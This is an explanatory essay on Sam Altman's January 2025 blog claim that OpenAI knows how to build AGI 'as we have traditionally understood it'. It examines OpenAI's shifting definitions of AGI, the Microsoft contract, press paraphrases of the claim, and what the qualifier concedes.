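# OpenAI's January 2025 claim that it knows how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it"

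## What did Altman write in January 2025, and what led up to it?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of intellectual work, though people disagree about where to draw the line. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has pursued AGI since its founders announced the project in December 2015. In early January 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company was now "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". The sentence comes near the end of *Reflections*, a post on his personal blog that is mostly about the launch of ChatGPT, the strain of building a company around it, and the few days in November 2023 when OpenAI's board dismissed him and he then returned.

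Altman published the post on Sunday 5 January 2025, at 5:37 pm San Francisco time. The blog's feed, which runs up to Altman's *Sora update #1* (2025), lists *Reflections* at 01:37 UTC on 6 January, and UTC is eight hours ahead of San Francisco in winter. *Sam Altman offers clues about where OpenAI is headed*, in Fast Company, correctly dates the post to Sunday.

### The passage

The claim opens a three-sentence paragraph. In the second sentence, Altman turned to agents, AI systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. He believed that in 2025 "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" and that they might materially change what companies produce. He was less sure of this than of the know-how, about which he was "confident". In the third sentence, he restated a long-held policy of putting good tools into people's hands step by step, which he believed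 leads to good and widely shared results.

In the next paragraph, Altman wrote, "We are beginning to turn our aim beyond that, to superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. He expected superintelligent tools to speed up scientific discovery and so increase prosperity. He granted that this "sounds like science fiction right now" but was "pretty confident" that within a few years everyone would see what OpenAI saw. In an article on the post that week, Time noted that OpenAI might be changing its purpose, since it had until then stressed that its mission was to build AGI, not superintelligence. Altman was stating an intention, and he reported no results on superintelligence or AGI.

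He also left out most of what a reader would need to check the claim. He did not define AGI, as Wiggers (2025) pointed out at the time in *OpenAI is turning its attention to ‘superintelligence’*. He described no method either. The closest he came was the post's opening sentence, which says that OpenAI had moved on to "the next paradigm of models that can do complex reasoning", but he did not connect those models to the claim. He gave no date for AGI, and the only year in the passage is for the agents. Some press accounts supplied a date anyway. Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations as rumors swirl*, attributed to the same post a remark that superintelligence might come "in a few thousand days". That phrase is not in *Reflections*, and Time's account makes clear that Altman had used it in an earlier piece.

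Altman was much more cautious earlier in the post. Near the top, just after the words "As we get closer to AGI", he admitted that there is "still so much we don't know" and that "it's still so early". He then wrote that AI development had taken "many twists and turns" and that OpenAI expected more. He also foresaw new things to build that "we can barely imagine now".

Given these lines, Altman can hardly have meant that OpenAI had nothing left to find out when he said it knew how to build AGI. Some of the lines can be read as being about the business. The last one follows an account of how OpenAI had not expected to need a product company or so much money, and Altman may have been sure of the technology but unsure of the company. But the twists he mentions are in "AI development", and he admits ignorance about the approach to AGI itself.

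### The setting in late 2024

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Josh Tyrangiel, a journalist who interviewed Altman at length around the second anniversary of the release, described the first days in Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Future Under Sam Altman*. Many people inside the company thought the product was not ready and would fail. Usage rose by day and fell by night, but Altman noticed that each peak and each trough was higher than the last, and after about a week he told his colleagues that they had misjudged what they had. By Tyrangiel's account, a hundred million people used it within six to eight weeks. In *Reflections*, Altman wrote that weekly users later grew from about 100 million to more than 300 million in a little over a year. He ends the post by thanking Tyrangiel "for sort of prompting this", so the interview was part of the reason he wrote it.

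ChatGPT runs on a large language model, and the first stage in making one is pretraining. Engineers feed the model very large amounts of text and other data and have it repeatedly predict what comes next. After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right continuation slightly more probable. With enough of this training, the model can write fluently and has absorbed much of what the text contains.

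How good it gets depends on how much goes in. A scaling law is a measured regularity between the resources put into a model and its performance: as Fortune (2024) explained in a report of 20 December, performance should improve predictably with the size of the model, the size of the dataset and the computing power. Altman offered a looser version five weeks after the claim, in a post called *Three Observations*. The intelligence of a model, Altman wrote, roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it:

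intelligence ≈ log(resources)

"Intelligence" is Altman's word; researchers usually state scaling laws for something they can measure directly, such as the model's error in predicting text. A logarithm rises by the same amount each time its input grows tenfold. If ten times the resources produces one step of improvement, two steps take a hundred times the original resources, and four steps take ten thousand times. Progress under such a law is predictable but very expensive, so a company that believes in it has to keep finding money.

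In late 2024 people began to doubt that the scaling laws still held. Fortune described speculation from about a month before its report that models were improving more slowly than the laws had suggested. Windows Central's *Sam Altman says OpenAI can confidently build AGI* mentioned a suspected cause, a shortage of high-quality training data. Nolan cited reports that the major laboratories, including OpenAI, had "hit a wall", and wrote that some researchers hoped to get past it by building reasoning into their models. Tyrangiel said that whether the laws still held was among the industry's biggest questions, and among the hardest to answer from outside. Altman told Bloomberg's listeners he was "extremely confident" that OpenAI's models were not levelling off, and people in the industry disagreed about whether that was bluster.

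By then OpenAI had found something else to scale, reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and an algorithm adjusts it towards whatever earns a reward. The method suits mathematics and programming particularly well because a computer can often check whether an attempt succeeded. A reasoning model is a language model trained this way to work through a problem before it answers. It produces a long series of intermediate steps, which researchers call a chain of thought, in which it can try an approach, find a mistake and start again.

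OpenAI released an early version of its first such model, o1, on 12 September 2024. Its announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), says that a large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm taught the model to use its chain of thought productively. *Reverse engineering OpenAI’s o1*, in the newsletter Interconnects, highlighted the finding most important to the argument about scaling, which was that o1 performed better with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think. The computing power a model uses while answering, rather than during training, is called test-time compute. A user can pay for a longer chain of thought to get a better answer from the same model. OpenAI added that the constraints on scaling this approach differ substantially from those on pretraining, so a shortage of new text would not necessarily stop it.

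On 20 December, OpenAI announced a successor, o3. The organizers of ARC-AGI, a test of how efficiently a system picks up new skills, called o3's result surprising and important. OpenAI was still testing the model when Altman wrote *Reflections* sixteen days later. His confidence is understandable, since a newer way of improving models had just produced two strong models in about three months, while an older one seemed to many outsiders to be yielding smaller gains. But this is weak support for a claim about everything that AGI would require, because the newer method had been public for only months and nobody outside OpenAI could say how far it would go.

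OpenAI was also under pressure to raise money. It had recently raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion, in what Fortune (2024) called the largest venture capital round in history. On 27 December OpenAI (2024) announced that its board was reconsidering how the company's non-profit and for-profit arms should fit together, explaining, in a passage quoted by Quartz, "We once again need to raise more capital than we'd imagined." The board said investors wanted ordinary shares and a less unusual structure. According to Time, OpenAI was losing billions of dollars a year, had reportedly projected that annual losses could reach $14 billion by 2026, and did not expect a profit before 2029. It was losing money even on ChatGPT Pro, its $200-a-month subscription.

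Altman published his post nine days after the board's appeal. A chief executive who needs investors has an obvious reason to sound confident, so readers could reasonably discount the claim, but only so far, because Altman would have had the same reason to publish it if he believed every word.

### Who "we" are

Altman used "I" in the parts of the post about his dismissal but only "we" in the passage on AGI. That "we" can only be OpenAI, because it has products, a track record and a research program. Yet he published the post on his own blog, although he could also address the public from the company's site, as he did in December 2025 with OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025), an anniversary essay that bears his name.

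It is unclear whether Altman's blog is personal or official. Siegler wrote in *Observations About Sam Altman's Observations* that *Three Observations*, the next post after *Reflections*, seemed to be personal but read rather like an official post. Altman evidently expected people to take it as official. He thanked three people for reviewing drafts and added a footnote saying that his use of the term AGI did not alter OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, its largest backer. Under that agreement, Microsoft would lose access to OpenAI's models once OpenAI reached AGI. *Reflections* has no such footnote and thanks no reviewers. Its claim is therefore a statement by the chief executive about what his company knows. It carries weight because few people were better placed to hear what OpenAI's researchers thought, but Altman attached no technical paper and named no colleague who had checked the wording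 or shared his confidence.

### How the press shortened it

Within a day or two, Altman's sentence was circulating in a shorter and stronger form. A typical headline, from the technology news forum Slashdot, was *OpenAI Now Knows How To Build AGI, Says Altman*. It lacks "confident" and the closing qualifier "as we have traditionally understood it", which ties the claim to an older meaning of AGI. Slashdot did print the whole sentence underneath. It also presented the post as a shift because AI companies rarely give concrete timelines for AGI, although Altman had given none. Al-Sibai's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI Has Figured Out How to Build AGI*, on the futurist news site Futurism, had a similar headline, but its text stated clearly that OpenAI had not built AGI yet.

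Other versions changed the verb as well. Windows Central wrote in its headline that OpenAI could "confidently build AGI". Landi's (2025) *Independent* article, *OpenAI is ready to focus on ‘superintelligence’, boss Sam Altman says*, reported that the company was "already capable of building" AGI and never quoted the qualifier "as we have traditionally understood it". Being capable of building something is a stronger claim than knowing how. Someone may know how to build a power station but lack the money and the site, and have years of work ahead. Altman had written in the same post about OpenAI's "crazy amount of capital".

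The paraphrase furthest from Altman's wording came from a critic, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime skeptic of language models. He replied the next day with *Sam Altman thinks that AGI is basically a solved problem*, a piece that gave his own summary of Altman's view in its title and explained why he disagreed. Time then reported that Marcus "disagrees with Altman that AGI is 'basically a solved problem'". Readers could easily take the last four words for Altman's, but they do not appear in *Reflections*.

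By mid-January, rumors were spreading on the social network X that OpenAI had secretly built AGI. Nolan traced them mainly to teasing posts by OpenAI employees and to an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen about the company's reasoning models, though the press's shortened versions of Altman's claim may have contributed. On 20 January, fifteen days after the claim, Altman replied on X that the hype was out of control. "We are not gonna deploy AGI next month, nor have we built it," he wrote, asking his followers to cut their expectations a hundredfold.

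## What had OpenAI meant by AGI before January 2025?

By January 2025, OpenAI had described AGI in at least four ways: a definition in its 2018 charter, a looser one in a 2023 post, a five-level scale in 2024, and a financial test in its contract with Microsoft. A system could meet one of these standards and fail another, so whether OpenAI had built AGI, or knew how to, depends on which one is used.

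### The charter definition

OpenAI's Charter, a short statement of principles published in April 2018, defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Next Web covered the Charter on 10 April in *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018). Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, found the text unchanged since at least March 2019, the date of an archived copy.

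OpenAI promised that if another safety-minded project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it, typically once the project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The company evidently thought of AGI as an event people could see coming. It also expected AI to affect society broadly before AGI, so a large economic effect would not be enough to show that AGI had arrived.

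The definition is about work, so a system could meet it without being conscious or thinking as people do. In principle, anyone could test this by comparing what the system produces with what people produce. But almost every word of the definition can be read in more than one way, and OpenAI did not say which reading it meant.

OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous". A system is autonomous to the extent that it can complete a job without a person steering it. The word "highly", rather than "fully", allows for some supervision, which most employees also have, but the charter sets no limit on how much. If a program drafts contracts and one draft in twenty contains a serious error, but nobody can tell which, a lawyer has to read them all and is still doing much of the job. If a lawyer needs to read only one draft in a hundred, the program is about as independent as a trusted colleague.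 When Time explained the charter definition, it gave an example closer to the second case, a system that could manage a complex coding project from beginning to end.

A system has to do better than people to "outperform" them, but Fortune (2025) paraphrased the definition as doing tasks "as well or better than a human", which is a lower standard. OpenAI also did not specify which humans it meant, and it is much easier to outperform the average adult at tax law than a tax lawyer. People who do the job for a living are the fairer comparison, since the definition is about work. Nor did OpenAI explain how to compare a system with a professional if the system is slightly worse but a hundred times cheaper.

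*OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*, a column in The Daily Star, also raises the practical questions of whether anyone can measure this without putting the system to work, and what happens if laws or ethical concerns slow its use. An exam can show that a system answers medical questions better than doctors, but finding out whether it does a doctor's job better requires a trial in a hospital.

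The same column asked what "most people" means, but in the charter "most" describes the work. A system could therefore be useless at nearly half of all valuable work and still be AGI. It is harder to say how the work should be counted. Suppose an economy has 40 desk workers who each earn $100,000 a year and 60 physical workers who each earn $50,000. A system that outperformed people at all of the desk work and none of the physical work would cover 57% of the work by pay ($4 million of $7 million), but only 40% by number of jobs. The phrase "economically valuable" favors counting by pay, though OpenAI gave no formula.

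The work people are paid to do also changes over time. Once software can do a task almost for free, the price of the task falls and people move into work that the software cannot do. The standard for AGI therefore gets harder to meet as AI improves if "economically valuable work" means whatever people are currently paid to do, but stays the same if it means the jobs that existed in 2018.

OpenAI did not limit "work" in its charter to desk work, so on a plain reading the term includes the physical work of nurses, electricians and drivers. Fortune narrowed this to "cognitive tasks" in its paraphrase, but the word "cognitive" is not in the charter. OpenAI's 2023 post gives some support to the narrower reading, because it looks forward to help with "almost any cognitive task" and does not mention robots. Neither the charter nor the post settles whether physical work counts. Even on the plain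 reading, a system might qualify without doing any physical work if desk work alone made up more than half of the total, as it does by pay in the imaginary economy above.

OpenAI's own wording also leaves unclear whether AGI must be a single system. Its charter refers to "systems", while the definition on its structure page, quoted by VentureBeat, refers to "a highly autonomous system". Under the plural wording, a company might qualify by assembling separate systems for law, programming and accounts, whereas the singular requires one system to do everything. Time leaned towards the singular, explaining that AI already beats people in narrow domains such as chess and that the key to AGI is generality.

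### "Generally smarter than humans"

In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI restated its mission in almost the same words as in the charter but redefined AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". The new definition no longer mentioned work or autonomy.

This wording is looser than the charter's because "smarter" has no agreed measure and "generally" could mean "in every field" or "on the whole". The two definitions also cover different systems. A system that answers any question brilliantly but never acts on its own might be generally smarter than people, but it would fail the charter's test of autonomy. A set of dull, reliable programs that did most paid work would pass the charter's test, though few people would call them smart.

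OpenAI did not treat AGI as a sharp line in the post either. It wrote that the first AGI would be "just a point along the continuum of intelligence" and that progress would probably continue from there. It also warned about what a "superintelligent AGI" with the wrong aims might do, so in 2023 it counted superintelligence as a kind of AGI.

OpenAI used two definitions of AGI for at least a year. Its "About" page, *Our vision for the future of AGI*, still had the newer, looser wording in April 2024, while the charter stayed online with the older definition. OpenAI did not explain in its 2023 post how the two fit together.

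### The five levels

On Tuesday 9 July 2024, OpenAI's leaders showed employees a scale for tracking the company's progress. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI scale ranks progress toward ‘human-level’ problem solving*, executives and other senior leaders had drawn it up and regarded it as a work in progress. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) listed the names of the levels from the document, and Bloomberg explained most of them:

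1. Chatbots hold a conversation in ordinary language.
2. Reasoners solve basic problems as well as a person who has a doctorate but no tools to hand.
3. Agents can spend several days taking actions for a user.
4. Innovators come up with new ideas or help people to invent things.
5. Organizations do the work of an entire organization.

OpenAI told its staff that it was on level 1 and close to level 2, but not which level was AGI. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, noticed that the scale didn't mention AGI and asked whether it was level 5, level 4 or a level not yet included. She suspected that OpenAI might have left the term out deliberately because it had become so loaded, and that a place just below level 2 suited a company that wanted to look neither slow nor reckless.

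Journalists differed on where AGI fell on OpenAI's scale. Axios called the list "five levels of artificial general intelligence", which would make an ordinary chatbot a low grade of AGI. OpenAI cannot have meant that, because it was already selling a chatbot and did not claim to have AGI. Bloomberg described agents, the third level, as a tier "on the way to AGI", which puts AGI higher on the scale. The Decoder likewise presented the scale as a measure of progress towards AGI.

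Level 5 seems closest to the charter definition, since an organization contains many kinds of job. But the match is rough, because "an organization" could be a corner shop or a government ministry, and the scale doesn't specify how well the AI must do the work. Level 4 does not fit either, because most paid work involves no invention, so a system might meet the charter definition without being an innovator.

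### The agreement with Microsoft

In its contract with Microsoft, OpenAI had to settle what AGI was for a different, financial reason. When the two companies became partners in July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", a phrase that Willison traced through the company's later statements. OpenAI's page about its structure explained that the board would determine when the company had attained AGI, and that Microsoft's licenses and other commercial terms would not cover AGI.

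That decision mattered a great deal to Microsoft, which had built products such as its Copilot assistants on OpenAI's models and, according to Fortune, had put more than $13 billion into OpenAI since 2019. *OpenAI and Microsoft Duel Over AGI in High-Stakes Negotiation*, by Holmes, Palazzolo and Efrati in the technology news site The Information, reported that Microsoft had access to the technology through 2030, and that the only risk was OpenAI's board deciding that its AI could outsmart people. OpenAI alone could make that decision, and Microsoft reportedly worried that it would do so too early. The clause gave OpenAI bargaining power even if the board never voted.

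In December 2024, days before Altman's post, The Information reported that the contract contained a stricter test. According to documents that OpenAI had distributed to investors, an undisclosed 2023 agreement said OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled. That total was about $100 billion.

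The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* summarized the reported terms as two conditions: the systems had to outperform humans at most commercially valuable work, much as in the charter, and had to be able to produce $100 billion in profit. Many people took the terms to mean that OpenAI now defined AGI by the profit alone. The figure was a total over the years, not an annual profit. The passage Willison quotes requires only that the systems "have the ability to generate" the money, so OpenAI would not necessarily have had to earn it first.

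The figure makes sense because OpenAI had capped what its investors could earn. Under this test, Microsoft could not lose its rights to new technology until OpenAI had systems capable of earning enough to pay the early investors everything they were owed. That is a reasonable way to protect an investor but a poor measure of how capable a system is, because a company might earn $100 billion from a product that is merely useful to a billion people.

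Altman's claim had no effect on the contract, because the contract depended on whether OpenAI had achieved AGI, and he had claimed only to know how to build it.

OpenAI and Microsoft have since changed their agreement so that much less depends on a declaration of AGI. Under the new terms, which OpenAI (2025) announced on 28 October, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any such declaration. Microsoft's rights to models and products would run through 2032 and include models developed after AGI, so a declaration could no longer end them. The panel's confirmation would still end the share of revenue that OpenAI paid to Microsoft, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods unless these had already lapsed in 2030. Microsoft's exclusive rights would also last only until AGI. The announcement contains no definition for the panel to apply. In February 2026 the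 two companies stated that the definition in the contract had not changed, but again did not publish it.

Two months later they amended the agreement again. Microsoft (2026) announced on 27 April that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap, and that its own license would still run through 2032 but no longer be exclusive. Willison and The Verge concluded that the AGI clause was dead. That is a good inference, because fixed dates had replaced AGI as the end point for the payments and the main license, but Microsoft did not mention AGI in the announcement or say what had become of the panel or the research rights.

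### One system, four answers

To see how much the definition matters, suppose a company builds a system that does most desk work well. It drafts contracts, keeps accounts and writes software slightly better than a competent professional. It also makes serious mistakes often enough that a person has to check its work, and it cannot act in the physical world.

| Meaning of AGI | Is this system AGI? | How strong is Altman's claim? |
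|---|---|---|
| Charter definition (2018) | Probably not: it needs too much checking to be "highly autonomous", and desk work may or may not be "most" work | Strong: OpenAI knows how to make such a system reliable enough to work largely alone, and perhaps how to automate physical work |
| "Generally smarter than humans" (2023) | Arguably yes: the wording does not mention autonomy or physical ability | Weaker, and hard to prove wrong |
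| Five levels (2024), if AGI is level 5 | No: it does many of an organization's tasks but cannot run one | Very strong: OpenAI knows how to replace whole organizations |
| Microsoft contract (reported 2024) | Possibly, if it covers most commercially valuable work and could earn the early investors about $100 billion | Strong, but partly a claim about business |

Under the charter definition, the need for checking is a bigger obstacle than the lack of a body. If we count work by pay, the system might already cover more than half of it, but it isn't AGI because it can't work unsupervised. Checking also limits how much time the system saves. If a professional needs 40 minutes to check a job that takes an hour to do, the system saves at most 20 minutes, however quickly it works.

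The 2023 wording makes the claim much easier to believe. OpenAI would need only to make its models better at thinking, as it had just done with o1 and o3. In January 2025, two people could have agreed on the facts but disagreed about whether Altman was right, because one was using the 2023 wording and the other the charter.

### The most natural reading of "traditionally"

Altman most probably meant something close to the charter definition. It had been OpenAI's official definition for almost seven years, whereas the five levels were six months old and still provisional. The financial test was a term in an undisclosed contract, and readers had learned of it only days earlier. Time and Wiggers both quoted the charter definition to explain the claim at the time.

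The rest of the passage also fits the charter's definition. Altman predicted that agents would join the workforce, which frames AI in terms of work, as the charter did. He then placed superintelligence beyond AGI. That fits awkwardly with the 2023 post, where a superintelligent system is one kind of AGI, but it makes sense if AGI means a system that can do most jobs.

The main reason to doubt that Altman meant the charter definition is that he wrote "understood" rather than "defined". Near the start of the post, he also recalled that the founders had started OpenAI, more than two years before the charter, because they believed AGI was possible. He may have meant the broader idea they started with, a machine that can do roughly whatever a person can do with their mind. The charter definition was one later version of that idea. Under the broader idea, AGI would not have to do physical work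 and might not need a high degree of autonomy.

Even if he meant the charter definition, it leaves open how much supervision the system could need and whether it would have to outperform professionals or ordinary people, and he didn't specify either. His post could refer to a system that does an economy's office work under light supervision or to one that can also rewire a house.

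## What does "as we have traditionally understood it" concede?

Altman said OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI, but the words "as we have traditionally understood it" tie "AGI" to an understanding that OpenAI has held for some time. They also suggest that someone, perhaps OpenAI itself, now understands AGI differently, and that he was not making the claim about AGI in that newer sense. Philosophers of language call such a suggestion an implicature, which listeners infer from the speaker's choice of words and the speaker can later deny without contradicting himself.

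Altman did not explain how the traditional understanding of AGI differs from any other. He may have been limiting the claim to an older and easier standard, or signaling that AGI was no longer the goal. He may have wanted to keep the claim separate from OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. Or he may have conceded nothing, because the traditional standard was the demanding one in OpenAI's charter. The best evidence for choosing among these readings is his other comments on the term, starting with an interview published the same day.

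### The Bloomberg interview

Bloomberg published Tyrangiel's interview with Altman on 5 January. In it, Altman complained that AGI had "become a very sloppy term", as the payments news site PYMNTS reported in *Sam Altman* (2025). He said of OpenAI's five levels that "you can find people that would call each of those AGI". He hoped the levels would show the company's progress more precisely, so that people could stop arguing over whether a given system was AGI.

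Press coverage had already proved him right about the levels. Axios had described all five as levels of AGI, while *Sam Altman claims AGI is coming in 2025*, in Tom's Guide, applied the label only to the fifth. A PYMNTS headline then announced that OpenAI's new model "Passes AGI Threshold". Altman had said only that the model scored 87.5% on the ARC-AGI test, where 85% counted as a pass. He called the test "a North Star toward AGI", which implies a guide rather than a threshold.

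Altman mostly answered with questions when asked what AGI means. Keegan (2025), in *Altman*, a report for Sherwood News, quoted him asking whether the system would have to match the best people in a field or only the 98th percentile, how autonomous it would be, and whether it could start as a computer program and decide to become a doctor. "I don't have deep, precise answers there yet," Altman said, but he thought many people would call an AI "AGI-ish" if they could hire it as a remote employee and it was a great software engineer. Altman was at least admitting that he had no precise definition of AGI, and Keegan took his answer as an admission that he had moved the goalposts.

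Altman had a rough working definition of AGI, which Summify, a service that condenses recordings and articles, paraphrased as an AI system that can do what highly skilled people do in important jobs. This resembles the charter definition, and his unanswered questions are close to the ones the charter leaves open. So by his own account, the traditional understanding of AGI he appealed to was not precise.

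### Was the traditional standard an easier one?

A month before the claim, at the New York Times DealBook Summit, Altman said that OpenAI would probably reach AGI sooner than most people expected and that "it will matter much less". After AGI, he said, "the world mostly goes on in mostly the same way", though things grow faster. The obvious interpretation, reflected in the headline of The Verge's *Sam Altman lowers the bar for AGI* (2024), is that if AGI will change so little, it must be a modest technology, and knowing how to build it is a modest achievement.

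The "AGI-ish" engineer supports this, because software engineering is one occupation, and a system that did it superbly could still be useless at most economically valuable work. Fast Company also suspected that Altman meant something fairly near at hand. It thought the claim was about systems that can reason through complex tasks and control other software, and that he might even be suggesting OpenAI had already built some that could be called AGI.

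"Traditionally" refers to older definitions of AGI, which were harder to meet than the recent ones. The remote engineer standard came from an interview published that weekend. The charter definition was far older, and according to Fast Company it had replaced an even earlier standard, a system with the learning and reasoning powers of a human mind. Someone who wanted credit for meeting a lower standard would have done better to write "AGI as people now use the term".

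Five weeks later, in *Three Observations*, Altman offered a looser description. He called AGI a weakly defined term and said that OpenAI generally meant a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems, at human level, in many fields. That is a lower standard than a system that can "outperform" humans at "most economically valuable work", since it requires only human-level ability and only in many fields. This is the best evidence that he had an easier standard in mind in January, but readers of *Reflections* could not have known about it at the time.

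A weaker version of this reading is hard to dispute. AGI in the traditional sense is less than superintelligence, and Altman did not claim to know how to build superintelligence.

### Was AGI still the goal?

OpenAI begins the paragraph after the claim by turning its aim "beyond that", to superintelligence "in the true sense of the word". Read alongside "traditionally", this can sound as if the company was leaving AGI behind as an old ambition and moving on to a better one.

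Altman's statements suggest that OpenAI had not dropped the idea of AGI. At the DealBook Summit, according to Windows Central, he said that OpenAI intended to treat AGI as a milestone "along the way". Time's article on the claim quoted him as expecting a "long continuation" from AGI to superintelligence. *Reflections* also contains the phrase "As we get closer to AGI" and describes OpenAI's mission as ensuring that AGI benefits everyone.

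OpenAI took a similar view in March 2025, when it published a page about safety that treats AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. The Decoder reported this as a shift away from the idea of a sudden breakthrough, though OpenAI had already described the first AGI as a point on a continuum in 2023. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected to the page's account of how the company held back GPT-2 in 2019. He argued that OpenAI had released GPT-2 gradually, and so was already following the step-by-step approach that it now presented as a later lesson.

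OpenAI's leaders continued to name AGI as a goal. Later in 2025, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay and the AI Buildout*, Altman said the company was trying to build "very capable AI, AGI, superintelligence", without distinguishing the terms. The subtitle of OpenAI's December 2025 anniversary essay still refers to "the path toward AGI". In a 2026 interview with the newsletter Big Technology, *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman said of text models that "it is going to go to AGI".

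So AGI had gone from being the final goal to being a step toward superintelligence. Altman announced that change in the next paragraph of *Reflections*, where he turns to superintelligence, and it would be just as clear without the six-word qualifier.

### Was Altman avoiding the contract?

Readers had just learned of the financial test for AGI in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, so Altman had reason to choose his words carefully. "As we have traditionally understood it" could mean AGI in the ordinary sense rather than the contractual one. He made the same distinction in the footnote about Microsoft in *Three Observations*.

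The footnote shows that the issue mattered to Altman, or to someone who read his drafts, within five weeks of the claim. But it also shows that when he wanted to protect the contract he said so outright, which he did not do in *Reflections*. The reported contract definition also included wording close to the charter's, so appealing to tradition would have been a poor way to avoid it.

After the DealBook remarks, Beebom's *Sam Altman Downplays AGI Risks; Now Warns About Superintelligence* reported that many analysts suspected Altman of the opposite motive. They thought he was playing AGI down to end the exclusive arrangement with Microsoft, since if AGI is a minor event, OpenAI can declare it early and keep its next models to itself. On that theory, Altman would have wanted to blur the everyday and contractual meanings of AGI, whereas the footnote separates them. Neither motive is visible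 in the qualifier, and a reader can fully understand the sentence without knowing about the contract.

### Did he concede anything at all?

"Traditionally" can also make the claim stronger. A baker who sells "bread as we have always made it" is promising that the recipe hasn't changed. On this reading, Altman was assuring people that he meant AGI in the full sense OpenAI had always used, and had not weakened the definition to make his claim true.

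Several people who followed the company closely took it this way. Wiggers thought Altman more likely meant the charter definition than the financial one. Zvi Mowshowitz quoted the whole passage in *OpenAI #10*, an issue of his AI newsletter, and concluded that OpenAI was predicting AI workers that year, with "full AGI not far in the future" and superintelligence soon afterwards. He was alarmed by how much the passage promised and how little Altman had said about the dangers, and he saw no retreat in the wording.

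This is the most natural reading of the words, but the charter definition is demanding only if someone settles how autonomous a system must be and whom it must outperform. Altman told Bloomberg that he had not settled those questions, so he was relying on the authority of a strict definition without specifying how strict it was.

### Did Altman move the standard?

A critic can argue that OpenAI made AGI much easier to claim by shifting, over time, most of the benefits and risks it had associated with AGI to superintelligence. In 2023 the company wrote that AGI could bring abundance, speed up the economy and help discover new scientific knowledge. It also warned of misuse, "drastic accidents, and societal disruption". In December 2024 Altman said that AGI would matter less than people thought and that many of the safety concerns "don't come at the AGI moment". In *Reflections* he again promised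 abundance and faster science, now from superintelligence.

Over the following year, Altman grew more dismissive of the term AGI. In March 2025 he told Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, that it had become "almost completely devalued" (*An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About Building a Consumer Tech Company*). In August he told CNBC it was "not a super useful term", according to Newsio's *Sam Altman now says AGI, or human-level AI, is ‘not a super useful term’* (2025). In December he remarked that AGI had gone by with little notice, though the anniversary essay from the same month described a path toward AGI.

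If Altman can use the word like this, the claim can hardly fail, because OpenAI can say AGI has arrived if its models turn out well and that the word never meant much if they disappoint. Meanwhile, the company kept the benefits of using it. The Enlightened Spectator, in *Artificial General Intelligence*, pointed out that the term had been central to raising billions of dollars while Altman went from calling it sloppy to calling it not very useful. After OpenAI and Microsoft reached a new agreement in October 2025, The Decoder complained in *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless, then make it the linchpin of billion-dollar deals* that the two companies with the most at stake would decide when AGI had arrived, with no public criteria.

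Altman's defenders can answer that the public, not Altman, kept raising the standard for AGI as OpenAI's systems met the earlier ones. In an earlier interview alongside Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, he said that many people ten years before would have taken a system like GPT-4 for AGI, and that now they called it "a nice little chatbot". The Decoder's report on the interview, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says ChatGPT would have passed for an AGI 10 years ago*, describes this as an old pattern called the AI effect, which the computer scientist Larry Tesler summed up by saying that AI is whatever nobody has done yet. "I think it's great that the goalposts keep getting moved," Altman said, because it made OpenAI work harder. In *LIVE*, a talk at the investment firm Sequoia Capital, he recalled startup founders who had called GPT-3 AGI as early as 2020.

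There was also a good reason to raise the standard. Exams were a reasonable test of intelligence while only people could pass them. GPT-4 then scored better than 90% of people on several, but, as Altman said in an interview published by The Singju Post around the launch of GPT-5, a system that can do this "clearly does not replicate a lot of what humans are good at doing". A standard needs replacing if a system can meet it without having the ability it was supposed to measure. Similarly, the term AGI could cover several abilities while no system had any of them, but by 2025 a system might have one and lack the rest. Altman listed several for Thompson: doing some fraction of the economy's work, being general, making no silly mistakes and improving itself.

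In the same conversation, Thompson lowered the bar for AGI too. Altman described an agent as something that can do "a real chunk of work" on its own, and Thompson answered that this was "the AGI thing". Altman objected that such an agent might be good at only some kinds of task, though he added that some employees are like that too. Thompson then said he would count a great autonomous coding agent as AGI. He called this "a total redefinition", admitted that it was "almost a whole lessening of what AGI used to mean", and said he now used "superintelligence" for the older idea.

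OpenAI was right to look for a better term, since one that people apply to both GPT-3 and superintelligence can't be used to measure a company's progress. The defense is less convincing when applied to Altman's claim. He called the term sloppy in an interview that appeared the same day he used it for the boldest sentence in his post. He already had a replacement, and could have written that OpenAI was confident it knew how to reach level 4 or level 5. It is fair to replace a vague standard with a clearer one before the results come in, but Altman made his claim in the vague term and criticized the term afterwards.

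### The words and the intention

Nobody outside OpenAI can say what Altman had in mind when he added the qualifier. He may have been thinking of the contract with Microsoft, or of critics who would accuse him of lowering the standard for AGI, or he may have liked the rhythm of the sentence. More than one of these can be true. Worry about Microsoft might explain why he wrote the words, but it cannot be their meaning, because nothing in the post would lead a reader to it.

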